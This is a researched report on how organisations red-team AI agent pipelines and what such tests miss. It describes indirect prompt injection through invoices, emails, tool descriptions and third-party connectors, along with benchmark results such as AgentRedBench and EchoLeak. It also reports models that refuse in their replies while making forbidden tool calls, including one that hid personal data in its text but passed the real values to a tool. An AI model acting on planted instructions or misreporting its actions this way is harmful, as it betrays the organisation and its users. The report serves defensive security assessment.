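# Red-teaming AI agent pipelines in organisations: practice, coverage and gaps

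## What is an AI agent pipeline, and what does it mean to red-team one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about an invoice, an agent can open the invoice, compare it with the contract and pay it. An agent pipeline is the agent together with its tools, connectors, data sources, memory, identities, approval steps and any other agents it works with. Red-teaming a pipeline means attacking it as a real attacker would, with the owner's permission, to see how far the attack gets and whether anyone notices.

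The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similar definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This ability matters most for security testing because an agent can make a mistaken payment directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays in the conversation until a person acts on it.

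### One request, step by step

In 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and over time other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool and inherits the agent's permissions. The guidance describes the agent only briefly and doesn't specify its software, so the details of the following request are illustrative.

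**Instruction.** An employee asks the agent to settle a supplier's invoice if it matches the contract. Designers can also set a trigger, a condition that starts the agent without a typed request, such as a new invoice arriving in a mailbox. In either case, the developer has already written system instructions, a standing description of the agent's job and its limits.

**Context.** The scaffolding now collects the text the model will work from, called the context. It contains the system instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier tasks (the agent's memory) and any documents the task calls for, which here are the invoice, the supplier's email and the contract. Anything whose content enters the context counts as a data source. The organisation wrote some of this text, but the supplier wrote the invoice and the email.

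**Model decision.** The model reads the context and produces more text. The scaffolding interprets part of that text as a request to use a particular tool with particular values, for example to fetch a specific contract. The model never accesses the finance system directly. The result of each tool call goes back into the context and the model decides again, so most tasks take several rounds. Every tool that returns something is therefore also a data source, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model this way.

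**Tool call.** A tool is a function the agent can call to fetch or do something, such as sending an email or creating a payment. A connector joins the agent to the outside service that carries out the action. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. The connector presents a credential that serves as the agent's identity. This is an account, token or key that belongs either to the agent or to the employee it is working for. The finance system checks what the credential permits but has no information about why the agent requested the payment. Some organisations require a person to approve the payment before it goes through.

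**Changed record.** The finance system marks the invoice as paid and the money leaves the account. If another agent compiles the monthly spending report, it will probably take the entry as true. The employee sees only a message. An architecture diagram from Google shows a separate "rendering" stage that turns the model's output into what the user sees. Because the message is separate from the payment it reports, a tester has to check the payment itself.

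NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US catalogue of security controls, lists what an audit record should establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. For the invoice, the record would show that the procurement agent's account made a successful payment at a certain time. That record can be accurate without showing which text in the agent's context led to the payment. To trace that, an investigator also needs a record of the agent's prompts, tool calls and memory use. The six agencies want organisations to keep one, but point out that such logs become large and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

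### Instructions and data in one stream

The best-known attack on agents, prompt injection, enters at the context step. NIST's *prompt injection* glossary entry describes it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker interacts with the system as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and places instructions in content that it will later read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) uses the name "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. A direct attack on the procurement agent requires access that mostly only employees have, but anyone who can send the company an invoice could start an indirect attack.

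A language model can follow instructions that appear in an invoice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat a value as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text) and predicts the next token. Nothing in the model enforces the difference between the instructions and the email.

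Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by labelling outside content as data, training the model to prioritise its real instructions, or running a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way developers can prevent SQL injection. That prediction could turn out wrong, but the testing so far is consistent with it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, so the choice of model affects the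 risk but does not remove it.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions for a person who lacks them. On this view, designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work, and that the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. A hijacked agent that can only summarise invoices for a human reader will produce a bad summary, whereas the procurement agent, running on the same model and reading the same invoice, can access the finance system. Much of the danger therefore lies in the permissions, connectors and approval steps around the model, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

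### Four activities that share a vocabulary

People use "red teaming" for several kinds of work. Machine-learning researchers often mean any organised search for inputs that make a model misbehave, which is roughly how CAISI uses the term. Security professionals mean simulating an attack on an organisation. The six agencies cover both under one heading, where they advise probing agents for unexpected abilities and looking for loopholes. A company that buys "AI red teaming" could get any of the following.

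A model safety evaluation measures how a model behaves on prepared tasks, for example whether it produces harmful content. CAISI's hijacking tests are closer to red-teaming an agent pipeline. They used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich with four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking). In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack meant to steer it towards a second, malicious task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI added further malicious tasks, including sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Because the tools are simulated, the results can be compared across models, which helps anyone choosing between them. For the same reason, the results don't show whether a particular company's procurement agent has an account that can edit every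 contract in the repository.

In a penetration test, testers attack a real system, or a realistic copy, to find as many exploitable flaws as time allows. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* lists seven definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, often under set constraints. In the standard method from NIST's control catalogue, testers study the system with full knowledge of how it works, list its likely vulnerabilities and then test which ones an attacker could exploit. For the procurement agent, the result would be a list of flaws, such as an account with more access than it needs or a connector that accepts content from anyone.

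A red-team exercise starts from something an attacker wants. NIST's *red team* glossary entry, taken from a 2022 US government glossary, describes an authorised group that emulates an adversary to show the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders. NIST's *red team exercise* entry adds that the target is the organisation's missions or business processes, under realistic conditions. For example, the team might try to get a payment to a supplier that nobody approved. It needs only one route, so if it finds one on the second day, it can leave a dozen other flaws unexamined. Much of the exercise's value lies in learning whether the finance department queried the payment, whether the security team saw an alert, and how long either of them took.

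This works best when the defenders do not know a test is under way. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) calls this covert testing. Senior management approves the test without the IT staff knowing, and some organisations appoint a trusted third party to stop the staff from responding as if the attack were real. According to the guide, covert tests are slow and expensive, miss many vulnerabilities, and usually get in through the most basic ones. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) distinguishes AI penetration testing, which looks for every possible vulnerability, from AI red teaming, which simulates a targeted attack to test detection and response. 7ASecurity sells security testing for AI systems, so it has an interest in how buyers classify these services, but its distinction matches NIST's.

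In the remaining activity, the AI is the attacker. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), Google's head of red teams, argues that criminals will increasingly use agents to break into organisations and that red teams should build their own attacking agents to prepare defenders. He suggests automating one part of a classic exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance or movement between machines, keeping each result as a module, and later joining the modules under a coordinating program. He expects ransomware groups and other high-volume attackers to adopt such agents readily because they care more about speed than precision. Highly targeted attackers, he expects, will hold back for fear of making noise and losing access. These are forecasts, and Fabian says that concrete intelligence on what attackers are building is limited.

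Fabian's essay is about agents as attackers, and their target can be any corporate network, including one with no AI in it. In a test of an agent pipeline, the organisation's own agent is the target, and the attacker may be a person with an email account. CAISI drew the same boundary when it asked for information on agent security and told respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. The two subjects do overlap. Fabian notes that the tooling a company installs to help its own agents work efficiently will help a hostile agent just as much, and an attacking agent can target a company's agent.

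### Scope and rules of engagement

Two agreements limit what an authorised attack may do. The scope is the written list of systems, accounts, data and actions that the test may touch. The rules of engagement set the limits, the contacts and the conditions for stopping. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* glossary entry, these rules are established before the test starts and give the team authority to carry out the defined activities without further permission. The rules also protect third parties. Testers may come across legally protected information, and NIST suggests using the rules or a contract to settle how they must handle it. With the procurement agent, that information could include suppliers' bank details or the contents of an employee's mailbox.

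Suppose the organisation puts the agent, its mailbox and the contract repository in scope but reasonably leaves out the live finance system, because it does not want a test payment to reach a real supplier. The testers may get the agent to prepare a fraudulent payment, but they cannot find out whether the finance system would have refused it, a second approval would have caught it, or the money would have gone. Their report will contain no findings on the finance system, whether that system is secure or insecure, so a manager would be wrong to read the absence of findings as a pass.

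Excluding a component from a red-team exercise leaves more untested in a pipeline than in a set of separate systems. The six agencies observe that security risks in agent systems often arise from interactions between components. Excluding one component therefore also excludes every attack route that runs through it. If the email connector is out of scope, so is every attack that begins with a supplier's message, even though the agent is nominally under test.

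Even so, narrow scopes are normal. NIST's 2008 guide attributes them to limited resources, especially time. It adds that organisations tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt their systems, while attackers take as long as they need and use whatever works. The guide recommends combining tests with examinations (reviews of documents, configurations and logs), which rarely disturb a running system and are better at finding weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, a reviewer can read the settings of the procurement agent's account to see how large a payment it could make, without sending a test payment.

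## How many organisations test their AI agents, and how thoroughly?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of organisations that test their AI agents. Most published survey figures lie between about a fifth and two-thirds, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The lowest figure, 19%, comes from a question about agents, while most of the others come from questions about "AI", which also covers chatbots, coding assistants and fraud-detection models. Headlines sometimes confuse testing agents with monitoring them or with using AI to carry out tests, neither of which shows that anyone has attacked an agent to see what happens.

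### Surveys about testing "AI"

The highest figures come from Pentera, a company that sells automated penetration testing. For its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026*, Pentera (2026) hired the research firm Global Surveyz, which surveyed 300 US security executives in December 2025, all at C-level or vice-president level in organisations with at least 3,000 employees. Of these, 52% included the "AI ecosystem" among the targets they give their penetration testers. When asked which AI-related threats they test "as part of your red teaming or offensive security program", 68% chose prompt injection or other manipulation of a language model, and only 4% said they had not yet added any AI scenario.

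It is hard to reconcile the 68% of companies that test for prompt injection with the only 52% that include AI in their penetration tests. Some may test for injection separately, but respondents may also have ticked too many boxes in an eight-minute questionnaire. The 4% is less impressive than it looks, because the most popular scenario, at 72%, was AI-generated phishing and impersonation, which tests a company's staff and may not involve any of its own AI systems. Only 1% of the executives would tell their chief executive that they were very confident of defending their AI, an answer that Pentera worded as "well-prepared and tested".

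The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners at organisations that use AI or plan to (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). About three-quarters said their security team has a role in governing the organisation's AI. The most common governance activity was "AI security assessments and penetration testing" (30%), followed by helping other teams deploy AI securely (26%), writing policies (19%) and monitoring for breaches (16%).

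Bromiley does not print the wording of that question, so it is unclear whether respondents could choose more than one answer. The four shares add up to 91%, so they may have been allowed only one. If so, 30% is the share whose main governance activity is testing, and the share that does any testing would be higher. The category also combines penetration tests with assessments, and an assessment need not involve an attack.

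SANS Institute (2026) also found that 61% of practitioners use AI in their red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. They use AI as a testing tool, as Fabian recommends, and may never test an agent. The press release describes the increase as "Red teaming moved from minority to majority practice in a single year," which is easy to misread as a claim about how many organisations test their agents. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, and Zenity, which sells security for agents.

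Two smaller surveys produced lower numbers. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 28% of organisations had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. That figure comes from SandboxAQ, a security vendor that surveyed just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU. It is close to the SANS result, but this may be a coincidence, because a "full" assessment is a stricter criterion than the SANS category and SandboxAQ's respondents were more senior.

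The other survey, by the data-security company Kiteworks, found that 6% of education organisations had done any AI red-teaming. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) misreports this as a share of systems in its subtitle, "Only 6% of Student-Facing Systems Are Tested". Kiteworks questioned 225 people in ten industries. If each industry supplied an equal number, education had about 22 respondents, and the 6% represents about one person.

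### Surveys about agents

NeuralTrust, which sells security products for agents, asked the most direct question in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). In August and September 2025, 164 security and data leaders answered its online questionnaire, which included "Which agent security capabilities does your organization currently have in place?" Red teaming came near the bottom at 19%, behind activity monitoring (42%), role-based access control (38%) and filtering for prompt injection (27%).

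Many of those organisations had no agents to test. In the same survey, 46% had not started with agents, 40% were running pilots, 10% had agents fully in production and 4% were scaling them across departments. In all, 19% of respondents said they red-team agents. If they all had at least a pilot, they would make up about 35% of the organisations with agents to test. Since only 14% had agents in production, some of the 19% must be testing pilots or counting tests of something else.

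NeuralTrust's summary makes these results harder to use. It states that 72% of organisations "have implemented or are scaling AI agents", but in the detailed results only 54% have at least a pilot. It also gives two figures for monitoring, 65% and 42%, without explaining the difference. The 19% figure matches the detailed results but rests on about 31 people.

A much larger survey covers control of agents rather than testing. Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 security and IT professionals in early 2026 for its *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), which the network-security company Netskope supported and published. Asked whether they could prevent a risky action by an AI system, such as an agent deleting a code repository, 9% said yes, 24% could prevent some actions, 35% would find out from the logs afterwards, and 32% had no view of what their agents did. According to the report's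 summary, 91% of organisations discover an agent's action only after the event, but that figure wrongly includes the 24% who can block some actions in advance.

These answers can't be used to work out how many organisations test their agents, because a company can log every action its procurement agent takes without ever having sent it a malicious invoice. The survey is more useful for judging what is at stake if nobody tests. In it, 40% of respondents gave AI tools or agents write access to email, and 8% gave them write access to identity providers, the systems that create accounts and grant permissions.

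### Coverage, frequency and responsibility

The share of systems tested also matters, because an organisation that tests one agent out of fifty can truthfully say that it tests agents. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes and sells AI red teaming, surveyed organisations in six countries with annual revenue of at least $250 million. According to SecurityBrief Asia, two-thirds said they formally test 61% or more of their AI and machine-learning systems. The question covered every kind of AI system, and respondents could decide for themselves what counted as a formal test, so the survey doesn't establish that coverage of agents is this good.

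HackerOne nevertheless presented the result as a shortfall. *HackerOne Research Finds AI Security Gap as Testing Lags Behind Adoption* (Seals, 2026) describes a widening gap between AI adoption and testing. HackerOne puts the gap at 28 points by subtracting the two-thirds of organisations that test most of their AI from the 94% that run more AI than a year earlier. This subtraction has no clear meaning because a company that added one chatbot last year and tests all its AI belongs to both groups.

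Even an accurate coverage figure would include only the systems an organisation knows about, so the true share of agents tested is probably lower than the reported one. None of the 300 executives Pentera surveyed claimed full visibility of the AI in use at their company, and two-thirds called their visibility limited. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 23% of respondents described their adoption of agents as "shadow usage", meaning that employees run them without the IT department's knowledge. Agents that have been tested may still have connectors or data sources that the testers did not examine.

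There is very little evidence on how often organisations test their AI agents. Pentera found that 80% of companies that run penetration tests every quarter were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those that run them once a year. But these were penetration tests of any kind, and the figures measure confidence rather than results. Bromiley points out that an assessment will miss whatever changes afterwards. Agents could change quickly, since a team can add a new connector the week after the test.

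Responsibility for securing AI is often divided. In Pentera's survey, 56% said several teams share it, while 20% gave it to the security team, 16% to IT or infrastructure and 6% to an outside provider. Shared ownership is reasonable for a system that spans email, finance and identity, but each team may assume that another has arranged the test. Many organisations also lack the means to run tests. Asked for their two biggest barriers, half of the executives named a lack of expertise and 30% unclear testing methods, while only 17% named budget. In the SANS survey, 54% of practitioners said no established framework exists for auditing AI.

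Some pressure to test comes from insurers. Pentera found that 44% of executives had a cyber insurer that asks for proof of penetration testing of their AI, while 52% did not. A caption in the report gives this as 44% of insurance providers, which is a different claim, since one large insurer could cover many of the executives surveyed.

Companies that buy agents can also leave the testing to the vendor. In the SANS survey, 69% of organisations carry out AI-specific assessments of third parties, up from 57% in 2025. Yet 47% of the same group trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. Bromiley concludes that many of these assessments must be form-filling. That seems likely, although some organisations may audit their riskiest suppliers and trust the rest.

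### What developers disclose

Buyers who rely on vendors usually have little published evidence of safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, from ChatGPT Agent to business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers recorded what each developer disclosed and did not test the agents themselves. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

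Many developers publish something about the underlying model, but few describe tests of the agent built on it. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system and the results of its safety tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, only the same four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may also disclose very little about the tests they do report. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results.

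Anyone can check a public document, so this evidence avoids the main weakness of the surveys. However, a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues therefore mark entries without published results "none found" to distinguish them from a confirmed absence. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index supports the claim that most developers give buyers no test results for their agents, but it doesn't show how many developers test.

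It also leaves out much of what organisations run. It excludes agents that companies build for internal use and specialised ones such as legal assistants. When a company configures its own agent on a platform, the platform's developer cannot have tested the result. Microsoft could publish a full report on Copilot Studio without having seen the procurement agent a customer built with it, or the mailbox and finance account the customer connected.

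### Bug-bounty records

Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug-bounty programme or another channel for reporting vulnerabilities. In a bug-bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers who find and report flaws in its systems. The existence of a reporting channel allows testing but does not show that anyone has done any.

The largest published count comes from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which lists 1,121 programmes "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report" from July 2024 to June 2025, up 270% on the year before. These made up at most about 57% of HackerOne's more than 1,950 customer programmes. The count includes programmes that never mentioned AI but received at least one valid report of an AI flaw. HackerOne's press release (2025) left out this second criterion and stated that all 1,121 programmes "included AI in scope".

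Fewer than 1,121 therefore deliberately invited tests of AI, though how many fewer is unknown. HackerOne's customers have also chosen to pay outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, so they probably test more than most organisations do. Including AI in scope does not guarantee that researchers will test it, and only 19% of the researchers in HackerOne's survey worked on AI systems.

Reports of actual flaws are better evidence of testing. HackerOne recorded a 210% rise in valid AI reports in the year to June 2025. A year later, HackerOne (2026) reported a 222% rise over two years. If it counted the same way both times, reports roughly tripled in the first year and then grew by only about 4% in the second. The flaw categories it names differ between the two editions, so a change in counting could explain some of the apparent slowdown. Still, the two reports together do not support the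 steady growth in AI testing that the 222% figure alone would suggest.

### Why the survey figures are weak

Nearly all of these surveys were produced or backed by companies with something to sell, which can push the figures up or down. A vendor can use a low figure to tell buyers that they are exposed, as NeuralTrust does with its 19%, or a high one to tell them that their competitors are already testing. Pentera is closer to the second approach, presenting its results to security chiefs who want to compare themselves with their peers. The sponsor's business can also influence which questions are asked. Netskope sells tools that block risky actions as they happen, and the survey it supported dwells on blocking.

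A larger sample does little to correct self-selection bias. Cybersecurity Insiders reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which is correct for a random sample of 1,253 people, but this margin does not account for the possibility that people who answer a survey on AI security may differ from those who ignore it.

The answers also depend on who in the organisation gives them. SANS asked its practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior leaders the same question, and 50% of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. Part of this gap could be due to chance because the group of leaders was so small. It is still a reason to treat Pentera's figures as the upper end of the range, since all of its respondents were executives and few are likely to run the tests themselves.

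Respondents decide for themselves what "red teaming" means, which is the hardest problem to correct for. A company would tick the same box whether an employee spent an afternoon typing forbidden requests into its procurement agent's chat window, or testers spent three weeks trying to get a payment approved through a supplier's email and then checked the finance system to see whether the money had moved.

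## Which tools, connectors and data sources do tests leave out?

The simplest way to test an agent is to send prompts to its model and read the replies. For the procurement agent, a tester would type forbidden requests into the chat window and record how often the agent refused. This covers the employee's instruction and the agent's reply, but leaves out the supplier's email, the contract, the tool calls that fetch them and the payment in the finance system.

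### Refusing in words, acting through tools

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often act on it when they have tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to five open-weight models, first in plain chat and then with tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call.

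The 10% figure is less reassuring than it looks because Command R 7B, the model it describes, called a tool in response to only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. The requests were also worded differently when tools were present, because they named the tool to use, so the presence of tools may not explain the whole gap.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar split in six leading models of early 2026. They counted how many of each model's refusals, judged by its final reply, also came with a forbidden tool call. When the system instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals did, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the range across the six models to between 1% and 31%. In some cases GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its reply but passed the real values to a tool. A tester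 who saw only the reply would have recorded this as good behaviour. The tools were simulated and returned data to any caller, so these figures count attempts, some of which a real database might have blocked.

A refusal can also come too late. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports experiments in which models sometimes declined a request in words after they had already issued the tool call. This may do little harm if the call was a search, but if it was a payment, the money has already been sent.

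A test of the model alone can also find weaknesses that the agent doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, first by itself and then inside a six-agent sales-analysis assistant. Against the model alone, the attacks achieved 15 of 38 harmful objectives. When the researchers replayed those 15 prompts at 29 points in the assistant's work, the success rate ranged from 13% to 87%. New attacks inside the assistant also achieved some objectives that had failed against the model alone. These results suggest that a model's score is a poor predictor of the agent's, though the study covered one model on a low reasoning setting, and several of the researchers work at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

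Fogel (2026), in *Agentic Red Teaming*, offers two explanations for such differences. First, applications often summarise, trim or add to a conversation before the model receives it, and a prompt sent straight to the model skips those steps. Second, a test that reads only the model's text misses messages to other systems, changes to records and whatever the user's screen does with the reply. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, which sells this broader kind of red teaming, and gives no figures for how often either problem changes a result. The experiments above support the general argument, though none tested a company's live application.

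Nobody has published a count of what organisations' own tests leave out. The available evidence comes from reviews of research benchmarks, which show what published test sets omit, and from vendors' descriptions of what their customers and competitors do. A company's own tests may cover what a benchmark omits, but testers who rely on ready-made test sets will have the same gaps as those sets.

### Mail, calendars, tickets and web pages

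Outsiders can reach an agent through emails, calendar invitations, support tickets and web pages, just as they can through the supplier's invoice. Prompt-and-reply tests skip this content because the tester plays the user. To test it, someone has to place a message in a mailbox or ticket queue, get the agent to read it, watch what the agent does in other systems and then clean up. On a live system, the message might also reach an employee or another agent outside the test.

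A tester who asked Microsoft 365 Copilot forbidden questions and graded the answers would not have tried the attack route behind EchoLeak, a flaw in the product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and documents, and the attack started with a malicious email, as Dingeto and Leeney (2026) recount in *AgentRedBench*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of Microsoft's vulnerability record, describes an injection flaw that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

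Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the effects reach beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, neither of which the database assumed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers needed to do nothing. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the route existed in a widely sold product, but not that any company lost data through it.

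Since EchoLeak, Microsoft has published two advisories on other disclosure flaws in Copilot, both titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), one in May and one in June. The June advisory describes command injection that, like EchoLeak, discloses information to an unauthorised attacker.

### AgentRedBench

AgentRedBench, from June 2026, is the broadest published test of attacks through workplace content. Dingeto and Leeney of StackOne, which sells connectors for AI agents, simulated 24 services in nine families: nine productivity tools such as Jira and Notion, five communication tools such as Gmail and Slack, two calendars, two customer databases, a mixed pair (GitHub and the sales-call tool Gong), and one service each for file storage, recruitment, personnel records and system monitoring.

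In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes a legitimate request and the attacker controls only the content of a service that the agent reads. The request leaves something open, such as who should receive a reply, and the attacker exploits this. An attack succeeds if the agent passes the attacker's link to the user, sends a message to the attacker's address, or puts the attacker's text into a message to the right person. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a new attack for each run and has up to five attempts, revising after each failure. It also judges the results, and in a sample of 178 attempts, a second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with it 92% of the time on whether harm had occurred.

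Without any added defence, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the eight models. The rates were 64% to 73% for three versions of GPT-5.4, 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% to 81% for three Gemini models. Two other types of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against any model. In these, the user's request set an explicit limit, such as changing one field of a record and no others, so precise instructions may be a simple defence, at least against attacks of this sort.

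Dingeto and Leeney chose the 215 scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded. They therefore treat the success rates as upper bounds and emphasise the ranking of the models. The selection probably affects the ranking too, because choosing scenarios in which Haiku was vulnerable would inflate the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet.

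They also give success rates for 12 of the 24 connectors, but only for the OpenAI and Google models. The Gemini 3 Flash figures don't fit the reported overall rate of 81%. They work out to 57 successes in 107 scenarios, so even if every attack in the other 108 had succeeded, the overall rate would be 77%. The figures may predate a rerun, since the attacking model had failed to produce a valid attack in 75 of the original Gemini Flash runs. The averages below therefore cover only the other five models.

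| Simulated connector | Scenarios | Average success | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 9 | 91% | 78–100% |
| Salesforce | 4 | 90% | 75–100% |
| Trello | 9 | 89% | 78–100% |
| Google Calendar | 11 | 85% | 64–100% |
| Slack | 10 | 80% | 60–100% |
| Jira | 11 | 75% | 55–91% |
| Gmail | 12 | 70% | 25–100% |
| BambooHR | 12 | 68% | 42–100% |
| Outlook Calendar | 3 | 47% | 0–100% |
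| HubSpot | 9 | 40% | 22–56% |
| Asana | 9 | 36% | 0–89% |
| Intercom | 8 | 28% | 12–38% |

These rates don't show that Intercom is safer than GitHub, because each connector has so few scenarios that one more successful attack raises a model's rate by between 8 and 33 percentage points, depending on the connector. The simulations also leave out the real services' defences, so a low rate may only mean that the scenarios written for that connector were harder for the attacker.

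Fifty additional scenarios linked two services, so that the agent read the attacker's content in one and made a change in the other. Thirty-four of these attacks succeeded against Haiku. A company that tests its connectors one at a time would miss attacks like these.

Dingeto and Leeney propose a defence called AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each tool's reply before the agent does and blocks it if it resembles an attack. They took scenarios in which attacks had worked against three of the models and repeated the same attacks with the classifier in place. The attacks' success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11%. The classifier raised no false alarms on 110 legitimate replies, and it caught 99% of attacks arriving through four services absent from its training data. When models from other companies wrote the attacks, it caught 86% and 90%. These are good results, but the company that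 built the defence also built the test. The repeated attacks were also not written to get past the classifier, and an attacker who knew about it would adapt.

AgentRedBench simulates its services, so it cannot show whether a real mail filter would have stopped the message, whether the agent's account had permission to make the change, or whether an approver or the security team would have noticed. Real connectors also offer many more tools than each test includes. Salesforce's has 740 and Jira's has 316, but OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 at a time, so the researchers selected tools for each scenario. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that tests on real software with real, untidy data are more realistic, but simulated tests are easier to repeat and keep within a budget.

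### Tool descriptions and tool replies

In AgentRedBench, the services themselves are not malicious and only some of their content comes from an attacker, so it leaves out tools that are themselves hostile. A tool's description is in the agent's context from the start, so whoever writes it can influence even tasks that never use the tool. The description can also affect which tools an agent chooses without containing a hidden instruction, since agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

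A tester who only types into a chat window cannot change a tool description, because it loads before the conversation begins. Researchers have built test sets that do change these descriptions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that one of them, MCPTox, has 1,312 test cases and places malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools from 45 live MCP servers. Another, MSB, covers 405 tools and twelve types of attack. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, summarises the MCPTox results as high attack success with almost no refusals. There is therefore good evidence that the risk is real and can be tested for, but no comparable evidence on how many organisations test for it.

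A hostile or compromised tool can also return a false result, which the agent then treats as fact. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists this separately from poisoned descriptions. For example, a contract lookup tool could return a false match between an inflated invoice and the agreed price. The procurement agent would then pay the invoice and accurately report the tool's result. Nothing in the agent's reply would look wrong, so a tester would discover the problem only by comparing the payment with the contract.

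### Third-party connectors and add-ons

Many organisations get connectors from outside suppliers, who can change them after the customer has approved them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* describes "rug-pull" attacks, in which a component behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones, and that some tools load new software packages while they run. A test before installation cannot catch changes the supplier makes later. The connector may also run on the supplier's servers, which the customer's testers have no right to attack.

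There is fairly strong evidence that research tests neglect this area. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviewed 50 papers and found only two on how add-ons are published and reach an agent. Both were general software-engineering papers, not studies of agent security. None of the ten benchmarks in the review tests what happens when an add-on is compromised, or whether an organisation can withdraw a tool's access once it discovers the problem.

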